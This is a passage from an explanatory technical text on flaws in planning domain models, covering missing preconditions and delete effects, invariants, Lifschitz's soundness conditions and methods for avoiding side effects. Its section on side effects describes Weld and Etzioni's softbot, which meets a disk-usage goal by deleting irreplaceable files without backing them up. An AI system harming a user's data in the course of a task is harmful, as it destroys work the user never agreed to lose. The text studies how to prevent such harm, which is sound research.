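| load: parcel at *x* | 6 | loads p1 in A, although p1 is in C |
| unload: truck at *x* | 6 | puts p2 down in C from A |
| unload: parcel in truck | 4 | unloads parcels that nobody loaded |

Three of these omissions leave an object in two places at once: the truck's location in "drive", the parcel's location in "load", and the parcel's presence in the truck in "unload". In each case, the action deletes the fact it should have required. If that fact is false, the deletion removes nothing, and the add effect gives the object a second location. A check that everything is in exactly one place would catch these errors but miss the other three, where only the steps between states are absurd, as with the parcels that drive themselves.

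### Why authors leave preconditions out

Someone who writes a "load" action probably pictures a driver lifting a parcel into a nearby truck, and so doesn't think to specify that the truck must be there. The planner tries the action in every state it reaches. Parcel p1 is in C in 12 of the 48 arrangements, and the truck is also there in only 4, which are the ones the author had in mind. The flawed action is applicable in all 12, including the 8 where the truck is elsewhere.

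In "load(p1, t, C)", C is just a value for the parameter *x*, and only a precondition can connect it to the truck. The omission is easy to overlook because the notation reads like "load p1 onto t at C", which seems to place the truck in C.

Experts can also omit preconditions. Robertson (2012), whose *Planning in Incomplete Domains* was motivated by systems that learn a task from an expert's instruction, observes that these experts often leave out aspects of actions and even whole procedures.

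### The qualification problem

Even careful authors leave out some preconditions, because no list of them is ever complete. This is called the *qualification problem*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated it with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. An author can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

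McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, approaches missing preconditions through an old puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagines a dunce who suggests using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or have no oars.

In the river-crossing puzzle that McCarthy discusses, a classical planner would never use a bridge that the model doesn't list, because under the closed-world assumption that bridge does not exist. For the same reason, it would never account for a leak in the boat that the model omits. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning, which he called *circumscription*, that would assume a boat is usable unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. He writes that this works as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is a rule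 of conjecture in life, where a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out a plan based on such a conjecture. A classical planner has no such step and treats the listed preconditions as sufficient, as if the task were a puzzle.

No author can list every precondition. An omission affects which plan the planner chooses when satisfying the missing precondition would have taken extra actions. Suppose a model's rowing action doesn't require oars. If the oars are always in the boat, the plan is the same as it would have been with the requirement. If they are in a shed and fetching them takes two actions, every optimal plan will leave them there. An unmentioned leak can also ruin a plan, but it doesn't bias the planner toward bad plans, because no action in the model causes or repairs a leak.

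The same missing precondition can leave the optimal plan's length unchanged on one task and make it much shorter on another. Suppose the real truck holds only one parcel, but the delivery model has no load limit. One of the two 8-action plans for the swap obeys the limit, so the omission doesn't shorten the optimal plan, though an optimal planner may return the plan that breaks the limit. If both parcels have to go from A to C, carrying them together takes 6 actions, while carrying them one at a time takes 10.

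An action's effects can also keep a planner from benefiting from a missing precondition. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* describes a microwave oven that someone can start with the door open. Doing so leads to an error state and doesn't heat the food, so a planner whose goal is hot food closes the door first. If starting the oven always heated the food in the model, leaving the door open would save an action.

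The same paper discusses a spacecraft-style model with a buffer for four blocks of data and a goal of scheduling five data-producing activities. A verification program found a sequence that begins with both data-consuming activities while the buffer is empty. This is arguably a missing precondition, but a planner can't exploit it, because consuming nothing frees no space. The buffer fills after four producing activities, and the goal can't be reached. The paper warns that designers who try to fix such false alarms may restrict the model unnecessarily and block plans they need.

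A reviewer with limited time should start with the requirements that other actions must achieve or could undo. The truck's location is one of these, since only driving changes it and each drive adds an action to the plan.

### Preconditions that the model cannot express

If an action is missing a precondition on the truck's location, the model's author can fix it by adding one line. Sometimes the missing precondition cannot be expressed because the model leaves out the facts it depends on. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) treats this as a separate problem from ordinary modeling mistakes.

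Srivastava and colleagues' main example is Blocks World. In the standard model, a robot can pick up a block if its gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A real arm also needs a collision-free path to the block. Whether one exists depends on where the robot stands, the shapes of the arm and the block, the grasp, and the route. The standard model includes none of these. They remark that it would be accurate for a robot hanging from an infinitely high ceiling and lifting blocks by suction or magnetism.

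In a 2015 symposium paper, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto describe a robot emptying a dishwasher. The model records each dish's position on a grid, and the best policy according to the model may have the robot try to pick up a plate even when a spatula blocks every way of grasping it. This can happen even though the model allows for noisy sensors and uncertain movement. Giving "pick up" some probability of failure doesn't solve the problem either, because the modeler would have to work out everything that could happen, including all the ways broken dishes could scatter over the kitchen.

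A smaller example shows why no rewording of the action helps. In an accurate model, a robot picks up a block and places it somewhere. A modeler might reasonably simplify this model by dropping the predicate for a block being in the gripper. The state then no longer records whether the robot has picked up the block, which determines whether "place" moves it. If the modeler writes that "place" always moves the block, a planner can place blocks that the robot never picked up, just as the truck unloaded parcels that nobody had loaded. If the modeler writes that "place" may or may not move the block, no plan is guaranteed to move anything, even though the original problem was solvable.

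Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction *Markovian* if an action's effect depends only on the simplified state and not on how the robot got there. They prove that dropping a predicate preserves this property if no action tests the predicate. The detailed states grouped into one simplified state then meet the same preconditions, so an action changes them in the same way. The delivery model can safely ignore a parcel's color, but not its weight if the truck has a weight limit.

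One of the three proposed remedies is *angelic nondeterminism*, which lists several possible effects of an action and lets the robot choose among them. For example, if the simplified "place" action omits the direction of approach, the gripper may end up to the left or right of the block. The robot can approach from either side, so the angelic reading is correct to let it choose the outcome. Under the usual reading of nondeterminism, the environment chooses, so no plan can guarantee "left".

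When listing an action's possible effects requires too much geometry, the modeler can mark an effect as undetermined, for example by stating that placing a block may add some facts about which blocks obstruct which. The model is imprecise but contains no false statements, and a separate program can compute the exact facts when they matter.

The third remedy, called planning modulo abstractions, uses two programs in a loop. A planner finds a plan in the simplified model, and a program with the detailed model tests whether the robot can carry it out. If the robot can't, the second program returns a reason, such as a spatula blocking the plate, and the planner adds that reason to its model before trying again. The loop finds the preconditions that matter one failed plan at a time, but only if the detailed model contains the obstacles.

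The paper supports its claims with proofs and small examples, and does not measure how often plans fail on real robots. In a later position paper, *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, Srivastava calls the standard Blocks World an unsound abstraction whose plans can cause collisions. He also rejects the alternative of putting every detail into the model, since a household robot would not plan better with the circuit diagram of every appliance.

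### Planning with possible preconditions

A domain author often suspects that an action has a certain precondition but isn't sure. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2013) lets the domain author list possible preconditions and effects alongside the definite ones. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so the domain author lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

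Including or leaving out each possible item gives a complete model, or *completion*, so *K* possible items give 2<sup>*K*</sup> completions. The *robustness* of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds. Each item has probability 1/2 unless the model's author gives another figure, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that the items are independent.

Suppose the person modeling the delivery domain isn't sure whether the truck has to be present for loading or for unloading, and lists both conditions as possible. The model then has four completions, because each condition can be either included or left out.

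| Plan | Completions in which it succeeds | Robustness, each condition 1/2 likely | Robustness, each 0.9 likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 actions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 actions, p1 loaded from a distance | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 actions, truck never moves | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A planner that maximizes robustness returns a plan that works in every completion, such as the correct 8-action plan. Treating every possible precondition as real would give the same result here. On other tasks it may leave few plans or none, as Robertson notes about the equally pessimistic treatment of possible delete effects. The robot also can't recover by retrying a failed action, because an incomplete action behaves the same way every time, even though the author doesn't know which way that is.

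A plan can still succeed after one of its actions fails if a later action does the same job. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by assuming that an action whose preconditions are false changes nothing and that the plan continues. In one of their examples, a two-action plan succeeds in 6 of 8 completions under this rule, but would succeed in only 4 if any failed action ended the plan.

In *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, Weber and Bryce (2011) tested whether this kind of caution helps. Their planner, DeFault, looks for the smallest sets of possible items that together would make a plan fail, and prefers plans with fewer such sets. The 4-action delivery plan has two, because either missing test alone would make it fail. The 6-action plan has one, and the 8-action plan has none.

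They took four domains and randomly added possible preconditions and effects, up to ten thousand in a task. In one domain, for example, a printer module might accept only certain paper sizes. They compared DeFault with an optimistic version of itself that assumed these uncertain items would not cause failure. The DeFault version that counted only single items capable of causing failure found the more robust plan 629 times, compared with 155 for the optimistic version. It usually improved the plan when it found one, but it solved only 1,075 tasks within the limits of 20 minutes and 2 GB of memory, about 39% fewer than the optimistic version's 1,751.

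Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, report that their planner PISA found better plans in less time than an existing planner for incomplete models in most of the domains they tested. They also prove that computing the robustness of a given plan is #P-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### Omissions that nobody suspects

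These methods depend on the domain's author having listed the right uncertain items. In a review that NeurIPS published with the 2013 paper, a referee describes the method as covering cases where the designer "has some idea of what the unknowns might be". Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action neither requires nor changes a fact missing from its lists. Weber and Bryce's experiment can't measure the harm from forgetting an item, because the planner received a list of every uncertain item.

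The delivery task shows how large that damage can be. Suppose the author lists the truck's presence as a possible precondition of "load" but overlooks "unload", which doesn't check for the truck at all. The planner can load p2 in A and unload it in C without moving the truck, then drive to C, load p1 and unload it in A without driving back. This plan takes 6 actions. Because the truck is present for both loads, the plan succeeds in every completion and gets the maximum robustness of 1, the same as the correct plan with 8 actions.

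An author can reduce this risk by listing only what they know to be relevant or irrelevant and treating everything else as possible, an approach that Nguyen and colleagues mention their notation also suits. The forgotten test in "unload" would then count as possible. However, the number of completions doubles with each extra item, and the lists can contain only predicates that the model already has. Oars, for example, can't be listed as a possible precondition if the model has no predicate for them.

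Another approach takes the candidates from examples. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a weighted set of candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them, and an extension of PISA uses records of past successful plans. Known good plans can suggest a missing precondition, though they can't expose one by failing. In the 8-action plan that unloads p2 before loading p1, the truck is in the parcel's town before each load, which is the condition the author forgot. Both times, the truck is also empty and the other parcel is in C. Examples from other maps would soon eliminate the condition about C. They would eliminate the condition that the truck is empty only if some driver had loaded a second parcel with the first still on board.

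## Missing delete effects

A missing precondition makes an action available too often, while a missing delete effect leaves a fact true after the action should have made it false. Under the frame assumption, the planner can rely on that fact until another action deletes it.

Suppose "drive" adds the truck's new location but doesn't delete the old one. This omission is easy to make and to overlook because, in English, "the truck drove to B" implies that the truck is no longer in A. In the model, the old location remains true until an effect deletes it. After two drives the truck is in all three towns, and the parcel swap takes 6 actions instead of 8.

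| Step | Action | Truck | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | A | C | A |
| 1 | load p2 at A | A | C | in t |
| 2 | drive A to B | A, B | C | in t |
| 3 | drive B to C | A, B, C | C | in t |
| 4 | unload p2 at C | A, B, C | C | C |
| 5 | load p1 at C | A, B, C | in t | C |
| 6 | unload p1 at A | A, B, C | A | C |

This is the correct plan without the return trip. In general, a truck in the flawed model has to reach each town once and never has to go back. If a depot has one parcel for each of ten towns, and each town is on its own road from the depot, the correct plan has 10 loads, 10 unloads and 19 drives. The flawed model's plan has the same loads and unloads but only 10 drives.

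If the missing delete effect concerns a resource, the resource never runs out. If the drive action in Fox and Long's vehicle example doesn't delete the old fuel level, a vehicle that starts full is full, half full and empty at once after two drives, and it can keep driving. This error would also hide the misspelled road from Rome to Paris, because the task that had no plan would now have one. The truck with half a tank would reach Berlin, still count as half full, and drive on to Paris.

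The same mistake can produce states in which a robot's hand is both full and empty. *FixMyPlan* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) mentions a Blocks World author who forgets to specify how "unstack", which lifts one block off another, affects whether the hand is empty. It notes that a planner may still find a plan, but an incoherent one. In the standard model, "unstack" deletes the fact that the hand is empty. Suppose block A is on B, C is on D, and A and C should change places. This normally takes 6 actions, because the robot has to put one block on the table while it moves the other. Without the delete effect it takes 4, because the robot can lift C while still holding A, then stack each where the other was.

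### Omissions that ordinary goals never expose

"Load" and "unload" have one delete effect each, and omitting either one doesn't change the length of the best plan for the swap. The omission makes a visible difference only if we give the planner an impossible goal.

| Missing delete effect | Shortest plan for the swap | Impossible goal that the model now allows | Shortest plan for it |
|---|---|---|---|
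| drive: truck at *x* | 6 | truck at A and at C | 2 |
| load: parcel at *x* | 8 | p1 at A and at C | 6 |
| unload: parcel in truck | 8 | p1 at A and at C | 7 |
| all three | 6 | p1 at A and at C | 4 |

If "load" doesn't delete the parcel's old location, the truck drives to C, loads p1, drives back and unloads it in A. This plan takes 6 actions and leaves p1 in both A and C. If "unload" is missing its delete effect instead, the truck unloads p1 in C right after loading it, then drives to A and unloads it again.

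Neither omission can shorten the best plan on any map, as long as the goal names only one place for each parcel. The unloading that puts a parcel in its goal town depends on an earlier loading, which depends either on the parcel being in its starting town or on an earlier unloading, and so on back to the start. These steps form an ordinary journey that the correct model also allows. Deleting all other handling of each parcel therefore turns any plan from the flawed model into a correct plan that is no longer than the original. A modeler could run the flawed model on ordinary delivery requests for years and get good plans every time.

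After the usual 8 actions with the faulty "load", the error shows in the final state, where both parcels are in both A and C. But planners usually print actions, not states, and the extra facts don't affect the goal, which only requires certain facts to be true. They do cause errors if a script uses this final state as the next day's initial state. A request to return p1 to C then has an empty plan, because p1 is already listed there. A modeler can check for the problem by adding a negative goal, such as "p1 not at C". The faulty model then has no plan, since none of its actions removes a parcel from a town.

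A program can't recognize a missing delete effect from the form of the action. Someone has to know whether the action moves a thing or copies it. If "load" copied a file from a computer to a memory stick, for example, leaving the original in place would be correct.

Missing add effects are usually easier to find than missing delete effects, because they tend to make the task unsolvable. *PDDL Domain Repair*, by Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, demonstrates a repair program on a Blocks World model in which picking up or unstacking a block doesn't put it in the hand, and stacking it doesn't put it on another block. The program would find nothing to repair in a model that had all its add effects but no delete effects.

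### The delete relaxation

Many planners deliberately remove every delete effect, but only to estimate how far a state is from the goal. The resulting task is called the *delete relaxation*. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that extends this idea to numbers.

Relaxed tasks are easy to solve because facts only accumulate. A planner can apply every applicable action, add all the new facts, and repeat until the goal facts are true. The delivery task starts with 3 of its 11 changeable facts true, and each round adds two more.

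| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | truck at B; p2 in t |
| 2 | truck at C; p2 at B |
| 3 | p2 at C; p1 in t |
| 4 | p1 at A; p1 at B |

After four rounds all 11 facts are true at once, so every goal built from them is reachable. A round can include several actions, so a plan can have more actions than there are rounds. The shortest relaxed plan for the swap has 6 actions: two drives to reach C, and a load and an unload for each parcel. The faulty "drive" produced the same plan.

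The monotonicity result implies that every real plan is also legal in the relaxed task, so the optimal relaxed cost never exceeds the optimal real cost. In this example, the relaxed cost is 6 and the real cost is 8. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard on large tasks, so planners usually use a relaxed plan or another estimate that they can compute quickly.

The planner uses the estimate to decide which states to explore first, and it still checks the plan it returns against the full model, so an estimate that puts a truck in three towns at once does no harm. If the modeler forgets the delete effect, the full model also allows the truck to be in three towns at once, and the returned plan can rely on this.

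The relaxation also limits how much missing deletes can lower the cost of a task's best plan. If the rest of the model is correct, the best plan in the flawed model costs at least as much as the best relaxed plan and at most as much as the best correct one. For the swap, that means between 6 and 8 actions, whichever deletes are missing. If the relaxed and correct costs are equal, missing deletes can't lower the cost at all. This is true of taking p2 from A to B, which needs 3 actions in both models.

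A modeler who has only the flawed file can compare its best plan with the best relaxed plan. With the faulty "drive", both have 6 actions, so the delete effects in the file don't make the best plan any longer. That is a little suspicious for a task with a return trip, but many correct tasks have the same property, so I would treat it only as a reason to check the delete effects.

All of this, like the monotonicity result, assumes that preconditions and goals contain no negation. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) also notes this limit.

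Planners for incomplete models can reintroduce the error. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most approaches to planning with such models assume the most optimistic conditions, under which possible add effects happen and possible delete effects don't. If a modeler lists "truck at *x*" as only a possible delete effect of "drive", the 6-action plan succeeds under these conditions. A planner that also maximizes robustness would still choose the 8-action plan.

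### Broken invariants

An *invariant* is a property that holds in the initial state and that every action preserves, so it holds in every state the planner can reach. In the correct delivery model, the truck is always in exactly one town, and each parcel is either in exactly one town or in the truck.

A program can look for such rules by counting true facts. Suppose exactly one of the facts "truck at A", "truck at B" and "truck at C" is true at the start. "Drive" requires one of them, deletes it and adds another, and "load" and "unload" don't affect the truck's location, so exactly one is true in every reachable state. If "drive" lacks its delete effect, the count can rise to two and then three, and the program has to reject the rule. The program also has to check preconditions, because deleting a fact that was already false doesn't lower the count.

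The modeler then has to notice that an expected rule is missing from the output. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) gives an example from Rover, a benchmark about planetary exploration. A rover's store should always be either full or empty, but the program finds no invariant linking the two facts. The paper traces this to the action "drop", which is badly modeled. Because the program examines actions one at a time, it can point the modeler to the action that breaks the rule. (Rover's actions take time, and in models of this kind an effect at the wrong end of an action can break an invariant as well.)

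Some planners run this analysis anyway. Fast Downward, for example, uses invariants to combine facts into variables with several values. The correct delivery model needs three such variables, with 3, 4 and 4 possible values, which gives the 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 arrangements. With the faulty "drive", the truck's location no longer fits into one variable. In a language where the author assigns a location directly, the new value overwrites the old one, so there is no separate delete effect to forget.

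Other quick checks are less useful for this error. *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners* reports that a list of the objects each parameter can take, computed in a fraction of a second, immediately revealed several errors in a first version of a transport domain. In the delivery model, such a list would not reveal the missing delete effect in "drive", because the same 16 actions are usable at some point with or without it. Invariants also cannot reveal a change that the model has no predicate for.

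### Repeating an action as a test

Only a plan that should fail can expose a missing delete effect, as with other permissive errors. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) requires every step before the intended failure to be executable.

An easy way to write a bad plan that exposes many missing deletes is to repeat an action. The truck should not be able to drive from A to B twice in a row, and it should not be able to load or unload p2 in A twice in a row. In the delivery model, these three repetitions catch all three possible omissions.

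When a delete effect is missing, the error is in an action before the step that should have failed. If the truck drives from A to B and then loads p2 in A, the loading looks absurd, but the faulty action is the drive, which doesn't delete the fact that the truck is at A. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) advises looking for missing preconditions and effects in the earlier actions as well.

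A repair can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose the author prevents the double loading by adding a precondition to "load" that the parcel must not already be in the truck. The second loading now fails, as it should. But p1 still counts as being in C after the truck has delivered it to A, so the impossible goal "p1 at A and at C" is still reachable in 6 actions.

### Lifschitz on the semantics of STRIPS

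The original STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described the world with a set of logical formulas, which could include general statements about all objects as well as simple facts. It used a theorem prover to determine whether a precondition followed from them. Lifschitz (1987) showed that, with such formulas, plans can be unsound even though each operator looks right.

The delivery task can illustrate this. At the start, the truck and p2 are both in A, so an author could truthfully add the formula "wherever the truck is, p2 is there too":

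∀*x* (t at *x* → p2 at *x*).

If the goal is p2 at C, the correct plan has four actions: load, drive, drive, unload. With the extra formula, the two drives are enough. Each drive correctly deletes the truck's old location and adds the new one. But the formula isn't on the delete list, so it stays in the description, and the theorem prover derives "p2 at C" from "truck at C" even though the parcel is still in A.

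Lifschitz's condition excludes this. It compares an operator description with the real action, and calls the description sound if the following holds in every state where the precondition is true:

- The action is possible.
- Every atomic fact (a single predicate applied to objects) that was true and isn't on the delete list is still true afterwards.
- Every formula on the add list is true afterwards.
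- Every formula on the add list that isn't atomic is true in all states of the world, not just this one.

The initial description must also be true, and any non-atomic formula in it must be true in all states. Accepted plans then work in the world, which can be proved one action at a time. After each action, the atomic facts are correct because of the rules about deleting and adding, and the other formulas can't become false.

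The formula about p2 fails because it is true only at the start. "Every road runs both ways" passes, provided that no road changes. An ordinary missing delete effect violates the rule about atomic facts because the faulty "drive" action doesn't delete "truck at A", which was true before the action and is false once the truck has left.

These conditions allow surplus deletes, since removing a true formula from the description only loses information. In PDDL, however, an absent fact counts as false, so removing a true fact makes the description wrong. The machine-checked version in *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* therefore also requires that a deleted fact be false after the action, unless the action also adds it, and that a false fact stay false unless the action adds it.

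In *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, McCarthy (1985) relays a related point from Lifschitz, that STRIPS can be "unstable" when someone adds a true statement to its description. Suppose the added statement is that the truck is not at B. After a drive from A to B, the description contains both that statement and the statement that the truck is at B. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could prove that the parcel swap is finished after one drive.

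As McCarthy notes, descriptions that contain only independent atomic facts avoid this problem because a system can add or delete each fact separately. Many PDDL models, however, contain facts that aren't independent. In Blocks World, whether a block is clear depends on whether another block is on top of it, so if a model stores "clear" as a separate fact, every action that moves a block has to update it.

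McCarthy's own version stores only what each block is on, and treats a block as clear if nothing is on it. In his example, *a* is on *b*, *b* is on *c*, and *c* and *d* are on the table. A robot has to build one tower with *a* on *b*, *b* on *c* and *c* on *d*, which takes five moves. Suppose the "move" action doesn't delete a block's old position.

| How the model treats "clear" | Correct model | Old position not deleted |
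|---|---|---|
| as a stored fact | 5 moves | 3 moves |
| worked out from what is on what | 5 moves | no plan |

If "clear" is a stored fact, the robot puts *a* on the table, then *b*, and then moves *c* onto *d*. The model still has *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* from the start, so the tower counts as finished even though *a* and *b* are on the table. In McCarthy's version, *b* stays on *c* in the model, so *c* never becomes clear and can't move. The model's author therefore notices the error immediately. However, this version needs preconditions with negation, which not every planner supports.

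## Underspecified goals and unmodeled side effects

Even if a domain model is entirely correct, the planner can return an unintended plan because the goal omits something the author wants. Suppose the only goal in the delivery task is to have p2 in C. Of the 48 possible arrangements of truck and parcels, the 12 with p2 in C all satisfy this goal equally well. The shortest plan has 4 actions and leaves the truck in C, which is a bad result if the driver has to be back in A by evening.

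The stranded truck is a *side effect*, a change that the plan causes but the goal does not specify. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives a more harmful example. A user tells a softbot (a software robot) to bring disk usage below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. Backing up a file takes an extra action, so an optimal planner will skip it unless the task requires it.

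### Three ways to lose a file

Whether a planner could have prevented the damage depends on what the softbot's model contains.

| Problem | The softbot's model | Can a planner avoid the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforbidden change | records which files exist and which are on tape, but the goal mentions only disk usage | yes, if someone adds a goal or constraint |
| Omitted effect | records whether a paper can be printed, but deleting one of its figures doesn't change this | no, because the paper still prints in the model |
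| Missing vocabulary | records only how full each directory is | no, because no constraint can mention the file |

If the model predicts a change that the goal doesn't forbid, a planner can avoid the change once the goal rules it out. This doesn't work if the model omits the effect. For example, if the model doesn't show that deleting a figure makes the paper unprintable, adding "the paper can be printed" to the goal won't stop the planner from deleting the figure, because the goal stays true in the model. If the model lacks the vocabulary to express the condition, its author can only use a crude substitute, such as forbidding all deletions in a directory. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider some incompleteness inevitable because precise models are impractical.

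An author can test for the first two problems by making the harmful state the goal, as Pozanco and colleagues do in their work on shielding. If the planner finds a plan to reach a state where paper.tex is gone and not on tape, the model predicts the damage and the author can forbid it. If the planner finds no way to make the paper unprintable, the author should suspect a missing effect, since deleting a figure should make it unprintable.

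The printing example illustrates the *ramification problem*, the difficulty of representing the indirect consequences of actions. Deleting a figure directly removes one file but also makes every paper that uses the figure unprintable. A modeler could state this once as a general rule, "a paper can be printed only if all its figures exist", and have the program work out the consequences. Weld and Etzioni ban such rules from their models and require each action to list every predicate it changes. They call this requirement unpalatable but standard, and give the stored fact "clear" in Blocks World as an example.

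The ban simplifies the planner but leaves the author to work out the ramifications. The author has to restate the single rule about figures as a separate effect of "delete", "overwrite", "rename" and any other action that can destroy a file. Suppose the author remembers it for "delete" but forgets it for "overwrite", and then adds the goal that the paper remain printable. That goal rules out deleting the figure, but the planner can still free the space by overwriting it.

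A missing constraint is also hard to notice from the result, because the task still gets done. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured this for AI agents that work from instructions. When the instructions omitted constraints or stated them ambiguously, the completion rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. Leaving the goal unclear lowered completion by 57.2 points, which a user would probably notice.

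### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni address plans that make changes the goal does not forbid. They assume the model is correct and complete, and let the modeler state constraints that apply to every goal. They considered giving the softbot (a software agent) a utility function over states, but a planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one.

Let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the initial state, *W*<sub>*j*</sub> the state after the plan's *j*th action, and *W*<sub>*n*</sub> the final state. A constraint *C* can contain variables, and *C*θ is *C* with particular objects in their place. A plan satisfies **dont-disturb**(*C*) if, for every θ and every *j*,

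if *C*θ is true in *W*<sub>0</sub>, then *C*θ is true in *W*<sub>*j*</sub>.

It satisfies **restore**(*C*) if, for every θ,

if *C*θ is true in *W*<sub>0</sub>, then *C*θ is true in *W*<sub>*n*</sub>, or the goal implies that *C*θ is false.

The softbot's constraint, dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)), requires each file to be on tape or still exist, but the softbot doesn't have to recover a file that was missing and not on tape at the start. Because dont-disturb constraints forbid only new violations, they never contradict one another, and a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies stricter constraints called *avoid conditions*, which must be false throughout the plan. If an avoid condition is true at the start, no plan is legal.

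(One of Weld and Etzioni's examples doesn't fit their definition. They write that dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)) forbids changing *P* for any object. Taken literally, it forbids nothing, since the contradiction is never true in the initial state. Freezing *P* takes two constraints, one for *P*(*x*) and one for ¬*P*(*x*).)

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the goal. If the softbot can free space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the order. The goal overrides restore, which is meant for things like closing drawers and recompressing files. In the delivery truck example, the truck can never leave A under dont-disturb(truck at *x*), so p2 can't get to C. With restore(truck at *x*), the truck delivers p2 and drives home, which takes 6 actions.

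Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve subgoals. Before it adds one, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes when the effect would violate the constraint. The command "rm paper.tex" has the effect that paper.tex no longer exists, which violates the tape constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

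| Response | When the planner can use it | For "rm paper.tex" |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true in the initial state | no, because paper.tex existed |
| Confront | the effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false first | no, because "rm" deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | the constraint can stay true in another way, which becomes a new subgoal | yes, by archiving paper.tex to tape first |
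| Refuse | always; the planner drops the action and looks for another | yes |

The softbot therefore either archives the file before deleting it or frees the space in some other way.

Each check is fast, taking time O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint. The influence of the checks on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions can speed up planning by leaving fewer options to explore, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan or may never stop.

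For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds cleanup goals, abandoning any it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this can leave an avoidable mess. If two actions would both achieve the goal but only one makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, the planner may choose that action in the first phase and never reconsider it. They report that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, where most actions were reversible.

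They list other problems as open. Some goals legitimately use things up, as making an omelet uses eggs, and finding the plan that uses the fewest may again require comparing every plan. Their constraints can't express trade-offs, and they assume complete information and a world that only the softbot changes. They also considered having the softbot stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this extremely annoying.

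### Counting changed facts

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what someone thought to list. The opposite approach treats every change as undesirable unless the goal requires it. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) call this a conservative stance for cases where nothing more is known. They count one side effect for each fact that the plan makes true but the goal doesn't require, and one for each initial fact that the plan makes false.

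By this count, the 4-action plan that takes p2 to C has three side effects: the truck is in C, the truck is no longer in A, and p2 is no longer in A. Every successful plan has the third side effect. The 6-action plan that also drives the truck back to A has only that one, so a planner that minimizes the count chooses the 6-action plan.

Klassen and colleagues make an ordinary cost-minimizing planner minimize side effects by rewriting the task. Once the plan has reached the original goal, an "end" action disables all the ordinary actions. For each fact outside the goal, the planner must then use one of two bookkeeping actions. One costs 0 and requires the fact to have its initial value, while the other costs 1 and requires it to have changed. The lowest-cost plan therefore has the fewest side effects, and a robot carries out only the part before "end". Because the ordinary actions cost 0 in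 the rewritten task, the plan could include any number of unnecessary truck trips as long as the truck ended up in A.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original action costs and adds a weight ω for each fact that differs between the initial and final states. Goal facts count too, so the 4-action plan changes four facts and costs 4 + 4ω, while the 6-action plan changes two and costs 6 + 2ω. If ω is greater than 1, the 6-action plan has the lower total cost, and the truck drives home.

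The exact version of the method is slow. On 1,847 benchmark tasks, a planner solved 948 without the penalty but only 123 with it, at ω = 1. A faster approximation immediately penalizes each action for adding facts that were false at the start or deleting facts that were true at the start. With this approximation, the planner solved 893 tasks.

The approximation ranks the two delivery plans in the wrong order. It gives the 4-action plan a penalty of 6ω and the 6-action plan a penalty of 7ω, because the truck passes through B again on its way home and the penalty doesn't drop when it reaches A. More generally, the approximation can favor plans that cause fewer side effects, but adding cleanup actions to the end of a plan never lowers its penalty.

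Many benchmark tasks leave little room for improvement. With a weight of 1,000, the exact method changed fewer facts than ordinary optimal planning in 46 of 123 tasks. In one satellite task, it reduced the changes from 8 to 3 but raised the plan's cost from 9 to 12.

Minimizing changes works well for the stranded truck because the unwanted change is an extra one. It works badly for the softbot if deleting either paper.tex or five temporary files would free enough space, because deleting paper.tex makes fewer changes.

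| Plan | Changed facts outside the goal |
|---|---|
| delete paper.tex | 1 |
| archive paper.tex, then delete it | 2 |
| delete five temporary files | 5 |

A planner that penalizes all side effects equally deletes the irreplaceable file without backing it up, because the goal didn't ask for a copy on tape and making one counts as another side effect. Weighting the side effects could fix this, but the modeler would have to know which facts matter, and the method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

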